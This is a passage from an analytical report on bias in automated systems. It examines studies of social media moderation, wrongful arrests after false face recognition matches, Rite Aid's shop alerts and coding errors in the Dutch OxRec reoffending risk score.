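| Black / white | No significant difference | 1.4 | 16% / 10% | 2.5 |

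According to the study's summary, all three groups lost content and accounts more often than others. For Black users, the difference was statistically significant only for accounts.

A second survey asked 207 people who were conservative, transgender or Black, and who had lost content or an account, to describe what happened. Most of those who had lost content (68%) thought the platform itself had removed it, 23% blamed a volunteer moderator, and 14% did not know. The researchers compared the descriptions with the sites' rules:

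- Of 70 conservatives, 14 had lost posts containing clear misinformation, mostly about Covid-19.
- Of 66 transgender people, 14 had lost posts that a site treated as adult content although they seemed to follow its rules. One person's cat videos were flagged as sexual.
- Of 100 Black people, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with one of the conservatives.

Haimson and colleagues conclude that conservatives mostly lost posts that broke the rules, while transgender and Black users often lost posts that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. The evidence is weaker for Black users than for transgender users. Eleven Black participants had lost posts about racism, but just as many had lost adult content that broke the rules.

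The researchers also never saw the posts and relied on what users remembered and chose to tell them. Someone who accepted that a removal was fair would have answered no to the first survey. All the researchers were politically liberal and none was Black, which they acknowledge may have influenced how they classified the answers.

Later writers have treated the study's results as firmer than they are. DSA Observatory's *Disparate Content Moderation* (2023) cites the study as part of "clear evidence" that wrongful removals fall disproportionately on groups such as Black people. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) concludes from it that the platforms' moderation systems are biased against Black and transgender creators. The surveys support the claim that these users experience more removals they consider wrong, but can't show how often the platforms made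 a mistake.

### Posts about encounters with racism

Researchers who have the posts can measure separately how software and other users treat them. In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee and colleagues (2024) studied posts on a neighbourhood-based social network by people who described being targets of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent large language models, disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic, and users disproportionately flagged them for removal.

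*Won't you be my neighbor?* (Lee, 2023), a dissertation on the same subject that drew on millions of posts, compared posts describing racism with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Both usually describe something unpleasant, so a general dislike of complaints can't explain the extra flags on posts about racism. Some of those flags may still be reactions to particular words, since a person describing racism may repeat the slur they heard.

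This is stronger evidence than a survey of users' memories, and it suggests that switching off the software would not solve the problem. But flagged posts are not always removed, and reviewers might have rejected many of the flags. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post being suppressed thought worse of the community and their place in it. Lee and colleagues also found that rewording the community guidelines made people of different political views less likely to silence these posts.

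Members of minorities do not generally want less moderation. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) asked people whether a platform should remove certain comments and compared answers about identical comments. The predicted chance of asking for removal was 39% for Asian, 35% for Black and 33% for Hispanic participants. Lesbian, gay and bisexual participants asked for removal slightly more often than others (33% against 31%). A Black user can want a platform both to delete racist abuse and to leave up a description of it, so the platform can fail that user by removing too little or too much.

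### Automatic bans on Instagram

Companies can investigate much more than outsiders can, but most of what the public knows about their findings comes from leaks. *Facebook ignored racial bias research, employees say*, a July 2020 NBC News investigation, describes a test of Facebook's proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. In mid-2019, the company's researchers found that the rules would disable the accounts of apparently Black users in the United States about 50% more often than those of apparently white users.

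Three current and former employees said managers told the researchers not to share the result or do more work on racial bias in the system. Instagram then adopted a slightly different version of the rules and did not let the researchers test it. The 50% figure therefore applies to the proposed rules, and nobody outside the company knows the figure for the rules that took effect.

Facebook did not deny stopping some of the research, but said the methods were flawed. The researchers were not allowed to ask users their race, so they used an advertising category called "multicultural affinity", which the company assigned based on users' activity. If the category misclassified users at random, the true gap was probably larger than 50%. If the behaviour that put users in the category also made a ban more likely, the true gap could be smaller.

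The test also compared how often the rules would ban each group, but did not measure how often they would ban people wrongly. Someone would have had to review a sample of the banned accounts to find that out. Facebook could have answered its own objection by improving the method and repeating the test on the final rules.

### Ranking hate speech by severity

Facebook's other internal dispute was about the abuse its software missed. For years the company treated insults to white people or men the same as insults to Black people or women. In an internal chart from July 2019, leaked to NBC News, attacks on white people made up a larger share of what the software removed than of what users reported. The reverse was true for attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people.

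In November 2021, The Washington Post described a two-year project, known internally as "worst of the worst", that tried to change this. Researchers asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 examples of hate speech. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The others were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. White conservatives whom the researchers visited in Southern states largely agreed with the ranking.

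The team proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech only when it targeted Black people, Jews, Muslims, LGBTQ people or people of mixed race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could still report everything else. Executives rejected most of the plan in February 2020, objecting that it protected too few groups and would end the automatic deletion of attacks on women and Mexicans. A document prepared for Joel Kaplan, the head of public policy, also warned of a backlash from "conservative partners".

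The executives did approve one part. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) reports that the software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous remarks about white people, men and Americans. Such remarks still broke the rules, and users could still report them. The change led to about 10,000 fewer deletions a day.

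That number casts doubt on a claim in a leaked Facebook document from April 2020 that roughly 90% of the hate speech the company took down expressed contempt, inferiority or disgust toward white people and men. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles to Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* reports that Facebook's software removed 27 million pieces of hate speech in the last three months of 2020, or about 290,000 a day. A cut of 10,000 is about 3% of that daily total. If 90% of all removals had been of this kind, the cut should have been far larger, so the 90% probably refers to a narrower set of removals or a short period.

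Facebook said that its software found 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. This percentage does not measure how many of those removals were correct, or how much hate speech nobody found. It would have risen if the software had deleted thousands of harmless posts about racism before users reported them. Dwoskin and colleagues reported that Facebook did not publish the accuracy of its hate speech software or collect data on whether it removed some groups' posts more often.

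### Is one rule for everyone neutral?

Facebook defended its approach as consistent. A spokeswoman told NBC News that the company would struggle to decide which groups count as privileged or marginalised worldwide. A group that dominates one country may be a persecuted minority in another. The rejected proposal shows the difficulty, since its list of five groups left out women.

Applying the same rules to everyone can still produce odd results. The Daily Beast's *Facebook Censor Rules Don't Protect 'Subset' Groups From Hate Speech* summarises guidelines that ProPublica revealed in 2017, under which Facebook protected "white men" from hate speech but not "black children". Facebook treated race and sex as protected characteristics but not age, so it did not protect groups defined by both race and age. The law professor Danielle Citron, quoted in Fortune's *Facebook and Twitter in the News*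 (2017), objected that the approach protected the people who needed it least.

A uniform rule also affects speakers unequally. People who describe racism often have to mention white people, and some Black users told Dwoskin and colleagues that they had started writing "wipipo" for "white people" to avoid removal. Facebook's reviewers had trouble recognising posts that described racism because they could not see the surrounding comments, the accompanying photos or the author's profile picture, which the company withheld to protect users' privacy.

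The two sides define neutrality differently, one as equal treatment and the other as equal effects. A uniform rule treats the same insult the same way whoever it targets, but it can affect groups unequally, which is the usual complaint about disparate impact. Ranking insults by the group they target may reduce that inequality, but it treats groups differently. No policy can be neutral in both senses while some groups face more, or more harmful, abuse than others.

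The argument for a ranking is stronger when the ranking only sets what software should look for first. Developers have to choose which mistakes to fix, and Facebook's researchers found that the software concentrated on common, milder remarks such as "men are pigs" and missed rarer, more harmful ones. The company can change that order without permitting abuse of anyone, but it needs a measure of harm to do so, and a survey of users may underrate attacks on a small group that few respondents know much about.

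### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

The fullest outside examination of a platform's unequal enforcement compared Meta's moderation of Arabic and Hebrew posts. In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, and Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called for an independent examination. Meta hired the consultancy BSR, which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

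BSR interviewed staff and users and examined individual cases and internal data. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content, even after adjusting for the number of speakers of each language. Meta's systems also proactively detected possible violations in Arabic at a much higher rate. Meta more often left up posts that broke its rules in Hebrew than in Arabic. But both mistakes occurred in both languages, and Meta also missed incitement against Israelis and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

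One cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. BSR thought the Arabic classifier was probably less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, because that dialect is less common than some others and the reviewers who supplied the training data did not always understand it. Meta may also have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who spoke a different dialect. It had lost Hebrew-speaking staff in the weeks before the crisis, and on the busiest days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold.

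Other causes lay in Meta's rules and penalties rather than its classifiers. Its rules against praising dangerous organisations draw on US lists of terrorist groups, which focus disproportionately on Muslim organisations. Hamas governed Gaza, and the rules made no exception for praising its work as a government, so Palestinians could not share some kinds of political content that Israelis could. Penalties under these rules were especially severe. When Meta wrongly removed a post, the resulting strike could make the user's other posts harder to find, and it stayed on the account unless the user appealed.

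In the most conspicuous error, a worker at an outside contractor copied terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade and added #AlAqsa to a list of blocked hashtags. This hid the hashtag from search results on Instagram, where users had been posting about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. The error was clerical, but to an affected user it would have looked much like a biased algorithm.

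BSR found no evidence that Meta or its employees intended to discriminate, but concluded that the company's policies and practices had caused unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users. A group of human rights organisations welcomed the review, but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate" in a statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022). BSR based its finding about intent on what it saw inside the company, while the organisations pointed to years of complaints that Meta had failed to resolve.

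BSR's review contains no error rates. BSR said that the data Meta provided was not reliable enough to publish in detail, and that nobody knew what share of Arabic or Hebrew posts broke the rules. Higher violation rates could therefore explain some of the difference in detection, but not directly why Meta removed posts that followed the rules or why it had no Hebrew classifier.

According to Sissons (2022), in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four others, and said it was assessing whether another six were feasible. Lawfare reports that Meta declined only to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should affect moderation, saying it would rely on its own lawyers. Meta had already begun work on a Hebrew classifier and on sending Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect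 when BSR finished. BSR also asked Meta to measure wrongful removals and missed violations systematically during a crisis, which would make it possible to check whether the other changes worked.

### Public reports and lawsuits

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each official EU language. These reports can show that a classifier works badly in one of those languages, but they would not have shown the problem BSR found, because neither Arabic nor Hebrew is an official EU language. African American English counts as English, so the reports do not show its errors separately. The law also does not require platforms to break down error rates by users' race or religion.

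In January 2025 Meta announced that it would automate less of its moderation. Its software would still look for serious violations such as terrorism and child exploitation, but for less serious ones the company would usually wait for a user to report a post. This should prevent some wrongful automatic removals. But users also disproportionately flagged the descriptions of racism that Lee and colleagues studied, so relying on reports may preserve part of the inequality. The effect of reducing automation is hard to isolate because Meta loosened its hate speech rules at the same time and does not break down its published precision figures by group.

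Lack of data also makes discrimination hard to prove in court. Black creators and LGBTQ creators brought separate lawsuits in the United States accusing YouTube of restricting their videos because of who they were, and both failed. The constitutional right to free speech did not help them because it restrains only the government, and YouTube is a private company. In the Black creators' case, the judge accepted that an algorithm could discriminate by race, but found that comparing a small selection of restricted and unrestricted videos was not enough to suggest that YouTube's algorithm had.

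## Wrongful arrests and false accusations after face matches

People arrested after a false face match have lost jobs and homes and spent months in jail, harms that are harder to undo than a platform's mistaken removal of a post. At least 16 such arrests in the United States are publicly known. Lawsuits have opened the police files in some of these cases, so the error can be traced from the camera image to the jailing.

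### From a blurred image to a warrant

Robert Williams, a Black man who lives in a Detroit suburb, was the first person publicly reported to have been wrongfully arrested after a face match, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his side of the lawsuit, which the city later settled. State police staff described the face search under oath.

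In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Cameras filmed him from above and from a distance, and the brim of his baseball cap hid part of his face. A salesperson spoke to him face to face for about 25 seconds. Detroit police did nothing for five months, then asked the Michigan State Police to run a face search.

The state's system compared the thief's face with 49 million images, including driving licence photographs, according to Criminal Legal News. In the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), the examiner who ran the search said she chose one of three stills, cropped out the other people and submitted it to three algorithms. The FBI's algorithm returned no candidates. NEC's and Rank One's each returned 243, the number they always return when they find any. Almost all the faces on such a list must belong to the wrong people. Williams was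 ninth on Rank One's list and did not appear on NEC's.

Williams's absence from NEC's list was only weak evidence that he was not the thief, because Coulson's manager believed that the state had not updated that algorithm since about 2001, according to the ACLU's *Videotaped deposition of Krystal Howard* (2023). A better reason for doubt was that Rank One's new algorithm had matched the thief to Williams's expired licence but not to his current one, which was also in the database. No rule required Coulson to look at his other photographs, and she did not recall doing so.

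Coulson picked Williams after comparing facial features by eye. She testified that she "loved" the shape of his nostrils and the thickness of his lips. A senior colleague reviewed her choice but received only a report showing the two faces side by side, so the colleague could not judge whether another candidate looked more like the thief.

The report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give Detroit police probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Detective Donald Bussa took over the case in May 2019. Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court, so Bussa showed six photographs to a security contractor, who chose Williams. She had not been in the shop and had only watched the video. According to the complaint, another detective had already told her about the face match, and Bussa stood close by while she compared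 the photographs with a still from the video.

Bussa requested a warrant the same day. He described the search result as a "hit" and wrote that the contractor had identified Williams, without mentioning that she had never seen the thief in person. A magistrate approved the warrant.

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. He spent about 30 hours in jail. When detectives showed him the picture of the thief, he held it beside his face, and they realised they had the wrong man. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest. PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws* reports that the county prosecutor later apologised and said her office should not have brought the case.

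Detroit stopped allowing face searches for non-violent thefts more than three months before police arrested Williams. But the police did not apply the new policy to leads they already had, so the warrant for his arrest remained active.

### Why a line-up does not correct the match

A photo line-up is supposed to test a witness's memory by placing the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people the police do not suspect. A witness who remembers nothing should pick the suspect from six pictures about one time in six. That holds only if the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do, but a face search selects the suspect because they look like the culprit.

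Suppose a suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, and the witness would pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to 89%. But if the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60% of the time, being picked raises it only to 57%. These percentages are invented, but they show how the same identification can be strong evidence in an ordinary line-up and very weak evidence after a face search.

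The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, on witnesses who are shown someone software has found who closely resembles the culprit: "Of course they're going to pick him." Yu and Wessler, of the ACLU, attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups contaminated in this way.

In some cases police also steered the witness. Christopher Gatlin, a Black man, became a suspect in an assault on a security guard near St Louis after a face recognition search using a picture of a man whose face was partly hidden by a hood and surgical mask. The guard had a brain injury and told officers he remembered very little. He put Gatlin's photograph in the discard pile and pointed to another man, then became unsure. A detective urged him to imagine both men in a stocking cap, and the guard chose Gatlin. Police had no other evidence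 when they filed their complaint. A judge who later watched a recording of the session ruled that the identification could not be used in court.

Police sometimes skip the line-up and compare the two faces themselves. Louis Kelly, a Kentucky prosecutor, defended this to The Washington Post, arguing that officers have to be able to use common sense. An officer can catch an obvious error this way, but a resemblance adds little evidence because the software has already searched for a similar face.

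### What police overlooked

The table compares six other cases. Much of the evidence in the last column comes from the arrested people and their lawyers.

| Person | Where police sought the arrest | Time held | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | 11 hours | She was eight months pregnant, and the suspect on video was not |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | One night | He lived 300 miles away, and a restaurant worker had called the suspect a regular |
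| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | Nearly three months | Work records placed him about 400 miles away |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three counties in Maryland | Six months | She lived in Oklahoma and had posted on social media from there |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | More than five months | Bank records placed her in Tennessee |
| Christopher Gatlin | St Louis | 16 months | Police knew of nothing linking him to the scene |

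Police arrested other people despite evidence that should have ruled them out. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York in April 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Michael Oliver, arrested in Detroit in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Detective Bussa also obtained the warrant for Oliver, according to the *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2021), which makes him responsible for two of the earliest known cases. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else.

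How long people stayed in jail after a match often depended on bail, transfers between states and charges in other counties. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond, and he returned to jail after cutting off an ankle monitor during a conditional release. Lipps spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota. Kimberlee Williams waited 23 days in Oklahoma, then spent more than three months in one Maryland county's jail, according to the ACLU of Maryland. When that county dropped its charges, she was transferred to another jail because two neighbouring counties were still prosecuting her over the same misidentification.

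Some police forces accepted matches from searches they had not run. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a mailing list for police and private investigators, and someone on the list replied with her name. A detective then told the court that he had confirmed the identification by comparing photographs. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger based on a casino's match. The officer testified that police customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

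High similarity scores can make a weak lead look strong. Dillon's lawsuit says the software rated him "a 93% match" for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant (ABC News, *Man sues law enforcement*, 2026). Richardson's score was 85%, according to Oladeji's *North Carolina man says AI misidentification led to wrongful arrest* (2026). A similarity score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance of having found the right person, because that chance also depends on the quality of the picture, how many people are in the database and whether the culprit is among them.

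Better software may not prevent these arrests. The Florida system that produced Dillon's name uses algorithms from Idemia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. Idemia also supplied the software that did well in the National Physical Laboratory's test, though perhaps a different version.

The agencies disagree about who is to blame. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida system, told ABC News that results are never "matches" and that an officer who makes an arrest based on a result is solely responsible for it. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office says face recognition was not its only reason for arresting Richardson. The Michigan State Police says it relies on local investigators to corroborate its leads.

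Fargo police relied on a face recognition match in their case against Lipps, but according to her lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo considered the result too weak to support charges on its own. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she also claims the search used a photograph on the suspect's fake identity card and that the Fargo detective did not disclose this.

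### Reconciling the counts

By January 2025, the Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine as of March 2026, and Yu and Wessler listed fourteen that April. Everyone on the April list had been arrested by August 2025, so the increase since March comes from a fuller list of older cases, not from new arrests.

The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) puts the count at 15 by June 2026. The extra person is probably Richardson, whose case had become public the week before.

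Another case emerged in November 2026. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested for cheque fraud in Florence, Kentucky, in 2024, and is suing a detective who he says relied on a face match alone. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank at the time, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). His case brings the number of known arrests after false matches to 16.

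The total is 17 if it includes Jason Vernau, who is on the newspaper's list but not the ACLU's. Miami police were looking for someone who had cashed a fraudulent cheque, but the bank sent them the wrong video clip, which showed Vernau cashing a legitimate one. The software correctly identified him in the clip, so better face recognition could not have prevented his wrongful arrest.

These totals are minimums, because cases can take years to emerge. Police arrested Gatlin in August 2021, and the first news report of his case appeared more than three years later. Kimberlee Williams's arrest took almost five years to become public. When The Washington Post investigated, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring the authorities to disclose their use of face recognition. Police told the court only that Gatlin "has been identified". A defendant told nothing more may never learn that software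 was involved.

### How often police rely on the match alone

Individual cases cannot show whether this kind of police work is common, so the newspaper's reporters asked for records. They identified 75 departments that use face recognition, and 40 shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. For 17 of the 40, the records lacked the detail needed to tell whether officers had looked for other evidence. Among the remaining 23, the reporters found that 15 departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

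That is 65% of the departments with usable records. If all 17 departments with thin records had always found other evidence, the share would be 15 of 40, or 38%. If none had, it would be 32 of 40, or 80%. Departments that keep no records or refused to share them could be better or worse.

The study counts departments rather than arrests, so a department that made one such arrest counts the same as one that made dozens. It also does not show that the people arrested were innocent. Of the four people Florence police had arrested without independent corroboration, one pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three had cases still pending in January 2025. Osorio may have been one of those three, since the same department had arrested him the year before.

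New York police made 2,878 arrests after face searches in their first five years of using the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Trevis Williams's arrest is the only New York case on the ACLU's list. These figures don't give an error rate or show that mistakes are rare, because nobody has published a review of how many of the other arrests were wrong.

### Why most of those arrested are Black

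Seven of the eight people on the newspaper's list are Black, and the eighth, Vernau, is white. Yu and Wessler say most of the known cases still involve Black people, but several people whose cases became known after that list are white, including Killinger, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams.

Unequal false match rates are one possible explanation. Williams's complaint cites NIST tests in which two Rank One algorithms misidentified Black people far more often than white people. But the Michigan system returned either 243 candidates or none, so a higher false match rate could not make the list longer for a Black suspect. It could still mean that the wrong candidates scored higher, or that the examiner had closer lookalikes to choose from.

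Witnesses also misidentify people, and the complaint points out that they are more likely to do so when the person is of another race. The contractor who picked Williams from the line-up is white. A software error can therefore get past a human check more easily when the suspect is Black and the person checking is not.

The makeup of the database may also affect who is falsely matched, as Amazon suggested when it disputed the Congress test. The St Louis system searches more than 250,000 mugshots, and Gatlin's was there because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped. The overrepresentation of Black people in mugshots cannot explain Williams's case in the same way, because Michigan's system also searches driving licence photos and he had never been convicted of a crime.

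The race of those falsely accused also depends on whom police search for, since a false match is usually someone of the same race as the suspect. Woodruff's was the third known case in Detroit, according to the ACLU of Michigan (2023), and about three-quarters of the city's residents are Black. According to the police department's own figures, almost everyone it searched for in 2020 was Black.

All seven people on the newspaper's list whom the software had matched wrongly were Black. How strongly this pattern in the early cases suggests unequal errors depends on how many searches were for Black suspects. As a rough calculation, if half of all searches were for Black suspects and mistakes were equally likely in every search, the chance of that result would be 0.5⁷, or about 0.8%, which would make the pattern strong evidence of unequal errors. If three-quarters of searches were for Black suspects,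 the chance would be 0.75⁷, or about 13%, and the evidence would be weak. National figures on whom police search for would help show which assumption is more accurate, but most departments are not required to report even that they use the technology.

The list of published cases also depends on who finds a lawyer or a journalist. Civil rights groups publicized some of the early cases as examples of racial bias, which may have made cases with Black victims more visible. But people who cannot afford a good lawyer may plead guilty and never appear on any list. The published cases could therefore exaggerate or understate the racial gap.

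Seven false matches are too few to separate these causes, but much of the pattern could arise without biased software. Given the people Detroit police search for, nearly all of the city's false matches would fall on Black people even if error rates were the same for every race. Laboratory evidence on false match rates makes it likely that software adds to the inequality, but the arrests alone are not enough to measure how much.

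In *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, Johnson and colleagues (2022) compared American police departments and found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates where police had adopted face recognition. The study is observational, so departments that adopted the software may already have policed Black neighbourhoods differently. It also measured all arrests, not just wrongful ones. New York's 2,878 arrests after face matches amount to fewer than 600 a year, a tiny share of the city's total, so face matches alone seem unlikely to have a large effect on overall arrest rates.

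### False accusations in shops

Shops can accuse people without involving the police. Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to alert staff when someone on a list of suspected shoplifters appeared to enter a store. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, brought a case against the company in 2023. According to its complaint, many pictures on the list were poor quality and came from security cameras, employees' phones and news reports.

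Rite Aid staff confronted customers after false face recognition alerts, told some to leave and searched an 11-year-old girl, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The company had trained its employees poorly, which made it harder for them to recognise a mistake. A settlement bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years.

The inequality had two sources. Rite Aid had installed the system mainly in areas with disproportionately non-white populations, and the regulator also found higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. These effects multiply, so if residents of one area were twice as likely to shop at a store with the cameras, and each visit there were twice as likely to cause a false alert, they would face four times as many false alerts per Rite Aid visit. Equalizing the false positive rates would still leave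 them with twice as many.

The regulator compared stores rather than individual customers, so its comparison does not show the race of each person falsely flagged. Differences in lighting, cameras or the pictures on the list could have contributed to the higher rates. Whatever the cause, customers in those stores faced a higher risk of being falsely accused.

### A burglary in a city he had never visited

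Britain has far fewer publicly known cases. In one, police arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after a false match passed both of the human checks that British procedure requires. A single case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

Live face recognition has also led to mistakes, including the stop of Shaun Thompson in London. A person stopped in the street can show identification on the spot, but someone arrested after a retrospective search may need an alibi for a day long past. Gatlin thinks he was at home with his family when the security guard was attacked, but he had no way to prove it when police first approached him eight months later.

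## What inspectors and courts have found

Inspectors and judges can obtain documents that researchers cannot, but judges decide only the questions the parties raise. Courts have therefore allowed a tool without examining it for bias, and have faulted an institution without finding that its tool was biased.

### OxRec in the Netherlands

Dutch probation staff advise prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted people, and in 2018 they began using a risk score called OxRec. Staff answer 13 questions about a person, and the software estimates the chance of any new offence and of a violent one. It also puts the person in a low, medium or high band. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), found that staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

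Researchers at Oxford University had built the tool from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. Before the Dutch service adopted it, they tested it on 15,401 people in the Netherlands. It distinguished reoffenders from non-reoffenders less well there (an AUC of 0.68, against 0.75 in Sweden) and greatly overestimated reoffending. The researchers scaled everyone's score down by the same factor but did not re-estimate the weight of each answer.

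The inspectorate compared the probation service's software with the published formulas and found three mistakes, all dating from 2018:

- Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made the scores too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- The software treated anyone detained for less than six months as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula after all, so the two mistakes cancelled out.
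- The weight for drug problems in the general score was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which made drug users' scores too low.

Staff also had no way to record a severe mental illness such as psychosis. The software calculated everyone's risk as if they had no such illness, so it understated the risk of people who had one.

The inspectorate found the swap by reading the service's code. Researchers who relied on the published formulas could not have found it, because those formulas were correct. The inspectorate blames inadequate software testing for the years of delay in finding it.

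### How many scores were wrong

To estimate the effect of these faults, inspectors ran about 2.9 million combinations of answers, covering every possible case, through both the service's version of OxRec and a corrected one.

| | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct band | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Band too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Band too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds the 21% of wrong bands for general reoffending up to "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The 21% comes from a simulation, not a count of actual recommendations. The simulation gave very rare combinations of answers the same weight as common ones, so the share of real people in the wrong band could be higher or lower.

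The finding that most of the wrong scores were too low has the same weakness. The question about time in detention has four answers, and three of them are for six months or more. If each answer counts equally, three-quarters of the simulated people had been detained that long, and the swap lowered their scores. The real caseload also includes suspects and convicted people who were never detained, and the swap raised their scores.

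Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (*Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending*, 2026) that the mistakes arose in the local software, without the developers' involvement. He also said the inspectorate had overstated their effect, because his team had simulated 100,000 people and found an average difference of about 1 percent.

In the inspectorate's simulation, the general score was too low in 75% of cases, by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and too high in the rest, by an average of 6.2. When averaged, these errors largely cancel out, leaving a net understatement of about 2 points, although some individual scores were wrong by more than 15. If errors also cancelled out in Fazel's average, the two simulations' results may differ less than they seem to.

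### Possible discrimination

The coding mistakes did not depend on anyone's ethnicity, and correcting them would not settle whether OxRec discriminates. The concern about discrimination is over two of its 13 inputs, a neighbourhood score and the person's income level. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers both likely proxies for race or nationality. It says public bodies may use such inputs only under strict conditions, including showing that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. The probation service had never tested OxRec without them.

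The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could lead to ethnic profiling. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity and that the neighbourhood score changed the results by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate used this figure against the service, reasoning that a score with so little effect probably does not improve the predictions much. A small effect also limits the harm the score can do, but nobody has measured the effect of income.

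The inspectorate concluded that using the two inputs without these safeguards was unlawful. It did not compare scores or errors for people with and without a migration background, so it has not shown that OxRec disadvantaged one group. In March 2026 the government told parliament that the probation service was investigating this and would remove an input only if it led to unjustified unequal treatment (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026).

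The 21% figure partly mixes the two problems. The original Swedish model used migration background as an input. The Dutch service removed it to avoid direct discrimination, which the constitution forbids, and instead gave everyone the same fraction of its weight. The inspectors put it back in their corrected version, so some of the bands counted as wrong may result from a change the service had good legal reason to make.

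### Advice, sentences and the suspension

Probation staff could reject OxRec's result but had to give reasons. Their final judgment matched it in 78% of cases, though nobody knows how often they would have agreed without seeing it. The software showed staff the score immediately before asking for their own judgment, and a training podcast told them their judgment alone was as reliable as tossing a coin. The inspectorate found references to OxRec in 97 published court rulings.

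The inspectorate did not investigate whether wrong scores changed anyone's sentence. The government's reply, Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), says that nobody can now establish this, because each recommendation also depended on a person's judgment. The government later told parliament that it knew of no one who had been punished too harshly because of an algorithm, which is little reassurance if nobody can reconstruct the decisions. Jessica Westerik, a director of the probation service, said she could not rule out longer sentences or premature releases, but thought them very unlikely (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026).

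The service corrected the swapped formulas in autumn 2025 and suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the inspectorate's report came out. Staff still assess the risk of reoffending, and colleagues check their work. The service plans to bring OxRec back once it has made all the improvements. It is repeating the validation on Dutch data, according to the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Algorithm Register, a Dutch government database.

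### Two rulings on risk scores

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The judge referred to his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not check COMPAS's secret formula, that it judged him by group data, and that it improperly considered his sex.

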